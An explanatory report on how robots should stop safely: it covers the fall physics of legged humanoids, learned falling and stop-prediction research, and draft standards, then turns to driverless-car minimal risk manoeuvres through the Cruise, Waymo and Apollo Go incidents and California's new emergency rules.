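RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, which describes a German research project, explains that braking a humanoid's joints would turn it into a standing pendulum that falls over uncontrollably. Needless stops are also more dangerous with a humanoid than with a robot arm. If a loose plug stops an arm, the factory loses a few minutes, but a humanoid that loses power for the same reason may fall on someone.

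### How fast a humanoid falls

A standing robot behaves roughly like an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stiff rod that pivots at the floor. The further the weight leans, the more strongly gravity tips it over, so the lean grows faster and faster:

lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t × √(g/l))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and l is the height of the robot's centre of mass. The function cosh, the hyperbolic cosine, starts at 1 and soon grows almost exponentially. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and the robot is leaning 3 degrees when the power goes off, it will lean 8 degrees after half a second and 41 degrees after a second, and will be flat on the floor after about 1.2 seconds.

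A 64 kg robot releases about 565 joules in such a fall (64 × 9.81 × 0.9), more than fifty times the kinetic energy of an arm with 20 kg of moving mass at 1 metre per second. A person standing next to the robot also has little time to get away. Someone who takes half a second to react and then walks away at 1.6 metres per second will have gone about 1.2 metres when it lands, which is not far enough to clear a robot 1.8 metres tall.

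The calculation puts all the weight at one point. Spreading it evenly along a 1.8-metre body would lengthen the fall to about 1.4 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the feet do not slip, the joints lock and the robot starts at rest. A robot that is already tipping would reach the floor sooner. If the joints go limp, the knees may buckle and the body may drop almost straight down, which could take as little as 0.4 seconds. The calculated energy is slightly too high, because the centre of mass comes to rest a little above the floor.

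### How Digit's stop system changed

Agility Robotics came to this view through experience with its robot Digit. The company says that when it reached the robot's third generation, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop. It then added a safety controller but placed it outside the robot, and Digit fell if communication between the two failed. A robot arm that stops when it loses a signal stays safe if a wire breaks, but stopping this way created a new hazard in Digit. If each robot lost its connection once a week, a fleet of 150 would have about 21 falls a day.

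Agility next added an onboard safety controller to intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. It also gave Digit a category 1 stop that works even when communication fails. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), the controller provides safety functions at performance level d. This rating does not measure how often Digit stays on its feet while stopping, which also depends on its legs, sensors and balancing software.

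Agility decided that these measures were not enough to protect people nearby, so it kept the barriers. Melonee Wise, then its chief product officer, said at a trade show in 2025 that "zero" humanoids could safely share a space with people (Tech Briefs, 2025). She said makers of wheeled warehouse robots had solved an easier problem, because those robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, while a humanoid is useful because it touches things.

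Barriers also take up space. Daniel Diez of Agility says that a warehouse cannot put a 10-by-20 enclosure around each of 150 robots. If he means feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

Agility unveiled Digit 5, its barrier-free fifth-generation robot, on 15 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it can stop or sit down when it detects someone nearby. But customers cannot use it yet, and techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* puts general availability at the end of 2027. The robot is only "expected" to carry a CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European Union requirements. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, it would release about 1,140 joules in a fall, twice as much as the 64 kg robot.

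### Sitting, sinking and folding

A robot that sits or kneels before its power goes off has less far to fall. If the 64 kg robot lowered its centre of mass to 0.4 metres, it would have about 250 joules to release in a fall instead of 565. If it also rested on a wide enough base, it would not fall at all.

The drawback is that sitting takes time. If the robot needs 2 seconds to stop and sit, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time. The robot would have to detect them from at least that far away, plus an allowance for reach. A quick upright stop would need much less distance, but would leave the robot standing and still in need of power.

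A simpler method is damping, in which each motor resists movement more strongly the faster its joint turns. The robot then sinks instead of dropping. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for the four-legged RBQ robot, says that the emergency button on the robot's back puts all the joints into strong damping, while the one in the app cuts power to the motors. The legs do not lock when the power is off, so the robot can still slide or roll on stairs or a slope. The manual also warns against unnecessary emergency stops, because each loss of controlled balance adds risk.

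The German company Neura Robotics has an 80 kg two-legged robot called the 4NE1. The company's founder, David Reger, says in a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint that if a knee stops responding, the robot will first try to recover its balance. If it cannot, he says, it will collapse onto itself like an imploding building. This would keep the fall within a small area, but a robot with a dead knee may not be able to control which way it folds. Tests could show whether the method works by measuring how far from its feet the robot lands.

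### Wheels and distance

Some companies avoid the problem by building robots without legs. Dexmate, a California company, builds robots with long arms on wheeled bases that hold the battery and electronics. Its co-founder, Yuzhe Qin, told the Journal that such a robot "will not fall".

This view is nearly right. A robot on a wide base stays upright without power as long as its centre of mass is above the base. If the centre of mass is 0.4 metres up and 0.3 metres from the edge, the robot must tilt by 37 degrees before it tips over. If it holds a heavy load high enough to raise the centre of mass to 0.9 metres, it tips over at 18 degrees, and braking harder than about 3.3 metres per second squared could also tip it over. Designers can prevent this by limiting the robot's speed and load when its arms are raised.

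Cutting the power can therefore safely stop a wheeled robot, provided that it has brakes to hold it on a slope. However, most wheeled robots cannot climb stairs or step over obstacles. This may not matter in a warehouse with flat floors, and a customer there needs a good reason to accept the extra danger of legs.

The remaining option is to keep people away. A barrier has to stand further from the robot than it can fall or throw its load, which may be well over 2 metres for a tall robot with raised arms. Noble Machines, another Californian company, builds a two-legged robot for mines, construction sites and factories. It argues that replacing a person near toxic chemicals or heavy machinery is itself a safety measure. The argument is convincing if the person leaves the area, but less so if a colleague has to work beside the robot.

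### When a robot can still stop

A robot cannot always stop without falling. If it is running, or has one foot in the air, trying to stand still may make it trip. Researchers have begun to train neural networks to estimate, from moment to moment, whether a stop would succeed.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied a Unitree G1 humanoid that picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They recorded the robot's movements, recreated them in simulation and triggered a stop at many moments. Each stop was supposed to bring the robot to a standing posture without falling or colliding with anything. The risk was highest while the robot picked up or put down the object. Many of the failures were collisions in which the lower body stayed still but the upper body hit something on its way to the standing posture.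 A stop that always ends in the same posture can therefore be dangerous even if the robot keeps its balance.

In five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94% of the moments when a stop would fail, but only 70% of those when it would succeed. In simulation, the researchers could raise the first figure above 99% by making the network more cautious. They argue that this satisfies SIL 2, a safety grade with the same limit on dangerous failures per hour as performance level d.

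A percentage of correct predictions cannot be compared directly with a failure rate per hour. Suppose that once an hour a robot gets into a position from which it cannot stop safely. A network that misses 0.6% of these positions would miss one about every 160 hours, whereas level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. At this setting, the network also raised false alarms at 38% of safe moments.

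In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 humanoid to stop from whatever it was doing. In simulation, it stopped without falling from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. Its success rate was above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second but much lower at 2 to 3 metres per second.

The robot also uses two trained networks to decide whether to attempt the stop. If either predicts failure, the robot switches to damping and goes down. In a separate simulated test with 16,161 stops, 797 would have failed, and the networks wrongly approved only 31 of those. But they also rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked. A robot that always tried to stop would have fallen 797 times, while one that followed the networks would have gone down 2,288 times, nearly always with damping. Following them is worthwhile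 only if a failed attempt does at least three times as much harm as a damped fall.

The researchers then made 150 attempts with a real G1, triggering each stop near the riskiest moment of one of five movements. The stop failed in 28 of 30 attempts at the hardest movement and in 5 of 90 at the three easiest. The paper gives conflicting figures for the fifth movement. The researchers had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the networks' estimates, which is weaker evidence than a count from video.

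Some of the failed stops might have succeeded a moment later. A robot in mid-stride may do best to put its foot down before stopping. Long and colleagues' method does not include this option, and Sun and colleagues suggest it as future work.

### Learning to fall

When a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still reduce the damage. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a G1 in 162 situations. In most of them something pushed the robot, and in 18 a leg joint stopped producing torque while the robot walked. They compared four responses: letting every motor go limp, holding a fixed pose, still trying to stand or walk, and using a learned falling policy. Cutting the power makes the motors go limp, and this response did worst on all three measures of damage. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from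 a Few Demonstrations* (2025) also found that a limp G1 had the highest accelerations and joint forces.

In the learned fall, the robot spread its legs to lower its body and braced itself with its arms bent into a triangle. The researchers had to choose the training goal carefully, because when they simply rewarded the robot for using its arms, it pushed them out straight, which would probably have broken them. A real G1 also braced itself with bent arms when someone pushed it, but the researchers did not measure the impact.

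*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts a fall about 0.4 seconds before the robot hits the ground and then switches to a learned protective movement. In simulation, this cut the peak contact force by 68% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk, and by 59% compared with damping. On a real G1, it cut the peak impulse (force multiplied by time) from 367 to 286 newton-seconds compared with damping, a reduction of 22%. The gain on the real robot is useful but much smaller than the 68% reduction in simulation, partly because it uses a different measure and a stricter comparison. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although the researchers point out that falls on stairs and ledges often do the most damage.

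False alarms could also be a problem. The predictor wrongly reported a fall in 0.06% of stable moments, and it makes a new prediction 50 times a second. At the same rate in everyday work, it would raise about 108 false alarms an hour. The true number should be lower, because the researchers deliberately disturbed the robot in these simulations, and the predictor raised no false alarms when they gently pushed the real one. But even one an hour would be too many if each made the robot drop to the floor.

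The pose in which a robot lands also affects how easily it can stand up again. In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) taught a two-legged robot at Disney Research to fall softly into a pose that the user chooses, which could be one that makes standing up easy. The real robot fell without damage, though the researchers judged these falls by eye.

Padding can help even when the robot has no power. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes padding made from a material that is soft in normal use but stiffens on impact. When a 5 kg weight was dropped from 1 metre, a 12-millimetre layer reduced the peak force by 87%. Unprotected robot joints failed after about 20 drops from the same height, while padded ones still worked after 40. A padded 42 kg humanoid survived a 3-metre drop and a tumble down a long staircase. Padding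 also softens the blow to a person, but anyone the robot landed on would still bear its weight.

Most of these measurements concern damage to the robot. A fall that protects the robot may be more dangerous for a bystander. A robot that flings out its arms to protect its head, for example, could hit someone who would otherwise have been out of reach. Meng and colleagues' robot sometimes twisted its waist by 180 degrees as it fell. To protect people, a robot would have to detect where they are and fall away from them, and researchers would have to measure the force on a crash-test dummy.

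### When the battery, a joint or the software fails

A controlled stop depends on many of the parts that may have failed. The table shows what each response needs in order to work.

| Response | Power | Working joints | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop upright | Yes | Nearly all in the legs | Balancing |
| Sit or kneel | Yes | Most in the legs | Balancing |
| Learned fall | Yes | Most | Fall control |
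| Damped collapse | Little or none, depending on the design | Not all | Little or none |
| Padding or a barrier | None | None | None |

If the main battery fails, a backup could supply enough energy for the robot to sit down. Sitting down at 500 watts for 3 seconds would take only 1,500 joules, a small fraction of what a phone battery holds. The harder part is delivering this power instantly through separate wiring, so that a short circuit cannot disable both supplies. Designers can also arrange for the motors' windings to connect to each other when power is lost, which gives many robot motors some damping, or resistance to turning, without any supply.

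A failed joint is harder to replace. The G1 has 29 joints, and a second motor for each would add weight, making every fall more dangerous. A robot with a failed knee might learn to balance for a second or two while it lowers itself. Shi and colleagues' tests with failed joints do not show this, because they measured how badly the robot fell, not whether it could avoid falling.

The most difficult case is a failure of the balancing software. A safety controller may detect the failure, but it cannot bring the robot to a controlled stop if the same software has to carry out the stop. One solution is to give the safety controller its own, much simpler program that can only lower the robot to the floor. That program would still need a tilt sensor, and if it shared a faulty one with the balancing software, it would fail too. Agility says that Digit's onboard controller intervenes when the main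 software malfunctions, but its account does not specify which program then keeps the robot upright.

Because of these gaps, defenders of cutting the power are still partly right. A limp robot behind a barrier is safe for people whatever has failed, even if it breaks itself. Without a barrier, the robot needs a series of responses, each depending on fewer working parts than the last. It could try to sit, use damping if it cannot, and rely on padding if damping fails.

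### The draft standard and the rules until then

No published ISO standard yet covers this danger in factories. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, explains why the existing standards do not cover it. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

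The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with two legs, four legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In 2026 it was a committee draft, which ISO had sent to committee members for comment. It must still go through a wider consultation and approval, and the Journal reports that the responsible panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. A second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots.

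The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover homes or a humanoid that serves customers in a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. Manufacturers are closely involved in writing it, and the leaders of the American delegation include employees of Agility and Boston Dynamics. Manufacturers know the most about how these robots fail, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own robots can meet.

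Until then, general safety law applies. In the United States, OSHA enforces employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and an industry group is preparing a technical report on balancing robots. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. Agility plans to expand into Europe early that year, so Digit 5 will probably have to meet the new rules from the start. Machinery that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but there is no such standard for balancing robots. A manufacturer therefore has to identify the danger of falling in its own risk assessment and show that its solution is good enough.

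### Is the danger overstated?

Some roboticists think people worry too much. Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, told the Journal that the risks of humanoids need to be kept in perspective. His company's robots move at walking speed on wheels and do not have a crushing grip, so they put little energy into their surroundings. Humanoid makers also told the newspaper that they did not know of any of their robots killing or seriously hurting anyone.

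Porter's argument is strong for his own robots but weaker for tall legged ones, because moving slowly does little to reduce the energy of a fall, which comes from the robot's weight and height. A 64 kg robot walking at 1.5 metres per second has 72 joules of kinetic energy, about an eighth of what it releases when it falls.

Making the robot smaller helps much more. A robot of the same build but half the height would weigh about 8 kg and release only 35 joules. It would fall slightly faster, but it would be much less likely to injure an adult seriously. Requiring such a robot to have a backup battery and a certified way of sitting down might add a lot of cost for little benefit, although a small child on the floor beside it would still be at risk.

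The lack of known serious injuries is only mildly reassuring, because Digit robots have worked behind barriers and have had little chance to fall on anyone. Falls also become more common as fleets grow, as IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots* noted when 1,100 of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots were in use.

A humanoid can also hurt people without falling. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 recorded events involving people and humanoids into twelve types of accident. A fall onto a person was the most common type but accounted for only 18 of the events. Other types included blows from an arm or the torso, and hands crushed or pinched while the robot was passing someone an object. A robot that keeps its motors on to stay balanced can still cause accidents like these, so its safety controller has to limit what the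 arms do while the legs hold the robot up.

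## When driverless cars should stop and when they should keep going

A driverless car stays upright when its motors lose power, but it may stop in front of a lorry or across the entrance to a fire station. Its designers therefore have to decide where it should stop as well as how. They cannot fence off the road or control what the car meets there. Waymo alone provides over half a million trips a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so robotaxis are the largest test so far of robots that have to handle unexpected events in public.

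### Where a car should stop

SAE International, an engineering society whose definitions many regulators use, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not continue its trip. The movement that gets the car there is a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car at SAE's level 3 of automation may ask a person in the driver's seat to take over, but a level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

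The table lists the main options, starting with the one that demands least of the car.

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Another vehicle hits the car, or the car blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering and most sensors | The car hits a cyclist or a parked car on the way |
| Finish the trip, or drive to a depot, at reduced speed | Nearly everything | A second fault occurs, or the car meets something it cannot handle |

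A depot is the best place to wait and a traffic lane is the worst, so a car should usually choose the lowest row it can still carry out safely. The choice also depends on how long the car must wait. Suppose a car stopped in a lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash each minute, a car at the kerb has a 1 in 1 million chance, and pulling over carries a one-time risk of 1 in 20,000. Pulling over is then safer if help will take more than about half a minute. If half the car's sensors have failed and pulling over carries a risk of 1 in 500, the car should stay in its lane unless help will take more than about 20 minutes. These figures are invented, but they show why a car can reasonably wait in the road a few seconds for an answer, but not ten minutes.

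SAE's definition leaves open where the car may stop. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that simply pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away from the road in some conditions. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car has to slow to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in about 4 seconds and 35 metres. The original version of the regulation had the car stop in its own lane, but later amendments also allow it to change lanes.

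California relies more on evidence from the manufacturer. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires a company that wants to carry the public to give the DMV a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe. The safety case must cover faults, the limits of the system when it works correctly, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. For level 4 cars, the company must also report every time a car became immobilised in the previous 12 months.

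### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the road after such a collision, so the robotaxi tried to pull over. It dragged the woman about 6 metres, at up to about 11 km/h, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

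Pulling over would have been sensible if another car had scraped the robotaxi's door. An investigation that Cruise commissioned later found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view. The software briefly detected them but did not track them, so it planned its next move as if nobody was there.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so they would stay still after a collision like this one. The company lost its California permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

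The accident points to a danger in minimal risk manoeuvres in general. A car performs them after something has gone wrong, when its information about its surroundings is least reliable. After a collision, a car that cannot locate everyone who was nearby should stay where it is, even if it blocks the road.

### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to cross. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the helper sends advice about the safest action but does not drive the car. The car waits until the advice arrives.

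Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number, and answers slowed. At 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or calling them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself, and people had to fetch it in the remaining 60 or so. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

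The cars handled most of the dark traffic lights well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports at least 7,000 crossings at such lights. Even if every long stop had happened at a different crossing, the cars would have made about three-quarters of the crossings without a long stop. Some of the stops had causes other than dark lights, such as ordinary congestion.

The weak point was the number of helpers. If 20 helpers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 40 a minute. At 38 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly, but at 45 the queue grows by 5 cars every minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting and a new request takes nearly 7 minutes to reach a helper, although requests exceed the team's capacity by only an eighth. Waiting cars also block other cars, which may then need help themselves. Smith noticed that some stranded robotaxis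 were blocking others, so helpers may have had to free them in a particular order.

Waymo's account of a backlog suggests that its helpers were overloaded, because a request has to arrive before it can join a queue. Several experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, and some cars may also have had poor reception. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of driverless cars, called the incident an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars had trouble.

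The timeline supports him, since by 3 p.m. Waymo was already sending some cars back because its own buildings had lost power, almost three hours before it stopped taking passengers. City records also show trouble earlier than Waymo's account suggests. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so other crews could get through.

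Later that afternoon, a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Waymos also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one for 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most staff were too busy to write reports, so the true number was probably higher.

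Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights surge. The company can also mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they will help less in an emergency that raises a different question, such as whether a car may drive over a cracked road after an earthquake.

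### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake on freeways in 2026. On 11 and 19 April, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks a total of six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one incident that month, told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

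Waymo stopped driving on the affected freeways the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the company says the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car with fast traffic close behind it might treat moving into an empty lane beyond the cones as safer than braking hard.

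Waymo's recall covered 3,871 cars. The new software recognised roadworks better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be driving through them. Waymo also made it easier for remote helpers to assist a car that had entered a closed area. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo recorded eight cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on the company's later recall. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

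The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Most human drivers seeing one for the first time work out that they should stay behind the police cars. The Waymo tried to pass, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

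Waymo restricted where its cars could drive that same day, but on 9 November three more entered closed lanes. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The DMV will lift its order when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar situations. On 19 November Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes, covering 4,488 cars, and it was still working on a permanent fix.

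None of the eleven autumn entries caused a crash or an injury, and Waymo's figures show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Eleven is a small number for a service of this size, though most of its trips probably do not use freeways. But people were working on foot in some of these closed lanes, and a single car at full speed could have killed several of them. The DMV had good reason to act after the second series of incidents because the first remedy had not been enough.

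### Why fixing one error can cause the other

In the blackout, many cars waited at junctions they could probably have crossed safely. On the freeways, cars kept going when they should have stopped or stayed out. A manufacturer that corrects one of these errors can easily cause the other.

School buses are the clearest example. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymos stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo had built in features to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved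 off to clear the way.

Cities want robotaxis to get out of the way of ambulances and buses, and the features were meant to make them do that. In this case, the features sent cars past a bus that might have been letting children off. A similar failure occurred when Cruise's car moved to clear the road while a woman was underneath it.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let p be the probability that the way ahead is closed. Let G be the harm from going when it is closed, and S the harm from stopping when it is open. Stopping is the better choice if:

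p > S / (S + G)

On a quiet street, a needless stop does little harm. If G is 99 times as large as S, the car should stop whenever the chance that the way is closed exceeds 1%. On a freeway, other vehicles may hit a stationary car at high speed. If that makes S twenty times as large and G stays the same, the car should stop only when the chance exceeds about 17%. A blackout also raises S, because a waiting car may hold up an ambulance. A car that used the same threshold everywhere would therefore stop too readily on freeways or too rarely on quiet streets.

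Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose cars pass cones 10,000 times and the lane ahead is closed 100 of those times. With a bold setting, they enter 10 closed lanes and stop needlessly 50 times. With a cautious setting, they enter only one closed lane but stop needlessly 500 times. The cautious setting prevents nine dangerous entries but causes 450 more needless stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous it is to stop there.

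Slowing down is a useful compromise, and Waymo's June update used it. If a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 84 metres to stop from 65 miles per hour but only 24 metres from 35. A slower car also has more time to examine the cones. But it obstructs the traffic behind it, and slowing is not always enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo first responded by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. That prevents both errors but reduces the service.

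Better perception can also reduce both errors. In May 2026 a Waymo correctly stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When they had gone, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and collided with another vehicle. Waymo improved how its cars respond to manual traffic control and finished installing the remedy on 6 November. A car that stores an officer's last instruction does not have to be more cautious at other junctions, but it needs a way to detect when the officer has left.

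It is hard to predict whether a remedy will work. Waymo updated its cars' response to school buses in November 2025, but on 12 January 2026 one of them passed a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and that most of the violations that prompted it happened after the update.

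### When a whole fleet fails

Robotaxis in a fleet run nearly the same software, so a scene that misleads one, such as a line of cones, is likely to mislead the next, which is much less true of human drivers. That probably explains why five incidents happened in Phoenix on one day in April and seven in the Bay Area on one day in May. The school-bus error reached the whole fleet through a single software release. Shared software also lets companies distribute fixes quickly, as Waymo did in June when it updated all its driverless cars within two weeks.

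Cars that depend on the same service can also fail together. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. Police later said that more than 100 cars had halted because of a "system malfunction" and that nobody was injured, according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

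During a Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan, some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. Local media said that a few were stuck for nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

The cause is less certain. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. A commentary, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre that stopped each car where it was. The explanation fits the way the cars stopped together, but Baidu had not confirmed it by early September. By then the cars had returned to some outlying districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

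If the commentary is right, each car may have done exactly what its designers intended. Stopping in the lane is tolerable when one car in a city does it, because traffic can go round it and a technician can soon reach it. When 100 cars do it at once, they block main roads and the technicians cannot keep up, a danger that a manufacturer would never see by testing one car at a time. If 10 crews each needed 20 minutes to reach and move a car, the last passengers would wait more than three hours.

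San Francisco's cars could apparently still reach their helpers, who were too busy to answer promptly, while Wuhan's may have had no connection at all. Both failures would do less harm if a car could leave traffic by itself when no answer came. After waiting a minute, it could look for a gap at the kerb, provided its sensors still worked. The final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car to respond reasonably using only its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

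Companies can also prepare for surges in requests for help. They could limit the number of cars on the road to what their helpers can support during a surge, connect each car through several mobile networks and rank requests by urgency. Outsiders cannot judge how well Waymo is prepared, because its representatives declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car. Koopman worries that an earthquake could damage roads, cut communications and stop thousands of robotaxis just when ambulances need to get through.

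### What cities and fire services want

Firefighters mainly need a quick way to move a stopped car. In San Francisco, they first try hand signals. If those fail, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they may let a firefighter drive it. Each step takes a crew member away from the emergency. Brooks objects to this loss of control when robots fail around people.

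Phoning Waymo was no faster during the blackout. The city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times for a total of 2 hours 36 minutes, or about five minutes per call. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Similar delays had occurred on a smaller scale in June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes and the problem was solved only after the mayor texted the company.

California has since changed its rules. From July 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and give first responders a manual override, according to Particle News. Officials can also electronically ask a company to direct its cars out of an area, or away from it, within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speeds without withdrawing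 its permit, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The November order similarly let Waymo keep its service on city streets.

The two-minute rule will help least with cars that are already stuck. During the blackout, the city sent companies two messages, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., telling them to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:53 p.m., a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get Waymo to remove a car that was blocking the street. A car that is waiting for advice cannot leave when ordered to unless the order counts as advice or someone nearby can drive it away.

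San Francisco wants the state to go further and require companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. It also wants to know how many stops occur, where, and how long they last. Waymo treats its detailed reports of stops as confidential. The city has the stronger case on disclosure, because the stops happen on public roads and planners need to know whether cars tend to block the same fire station or bus route.

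City officials also told Waymo that removing its cars is not their job, and the company agreed that it relies too much on first responders. An override is still worth having because a firefighter beside the car can move it sooner than a technician across the city. But anyone who takes the wheel has to check under the car first, and the override must be hard enough to use that a thief or prankster can't drive the car away.

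## How a robot can notice that a situation is unfamiliar

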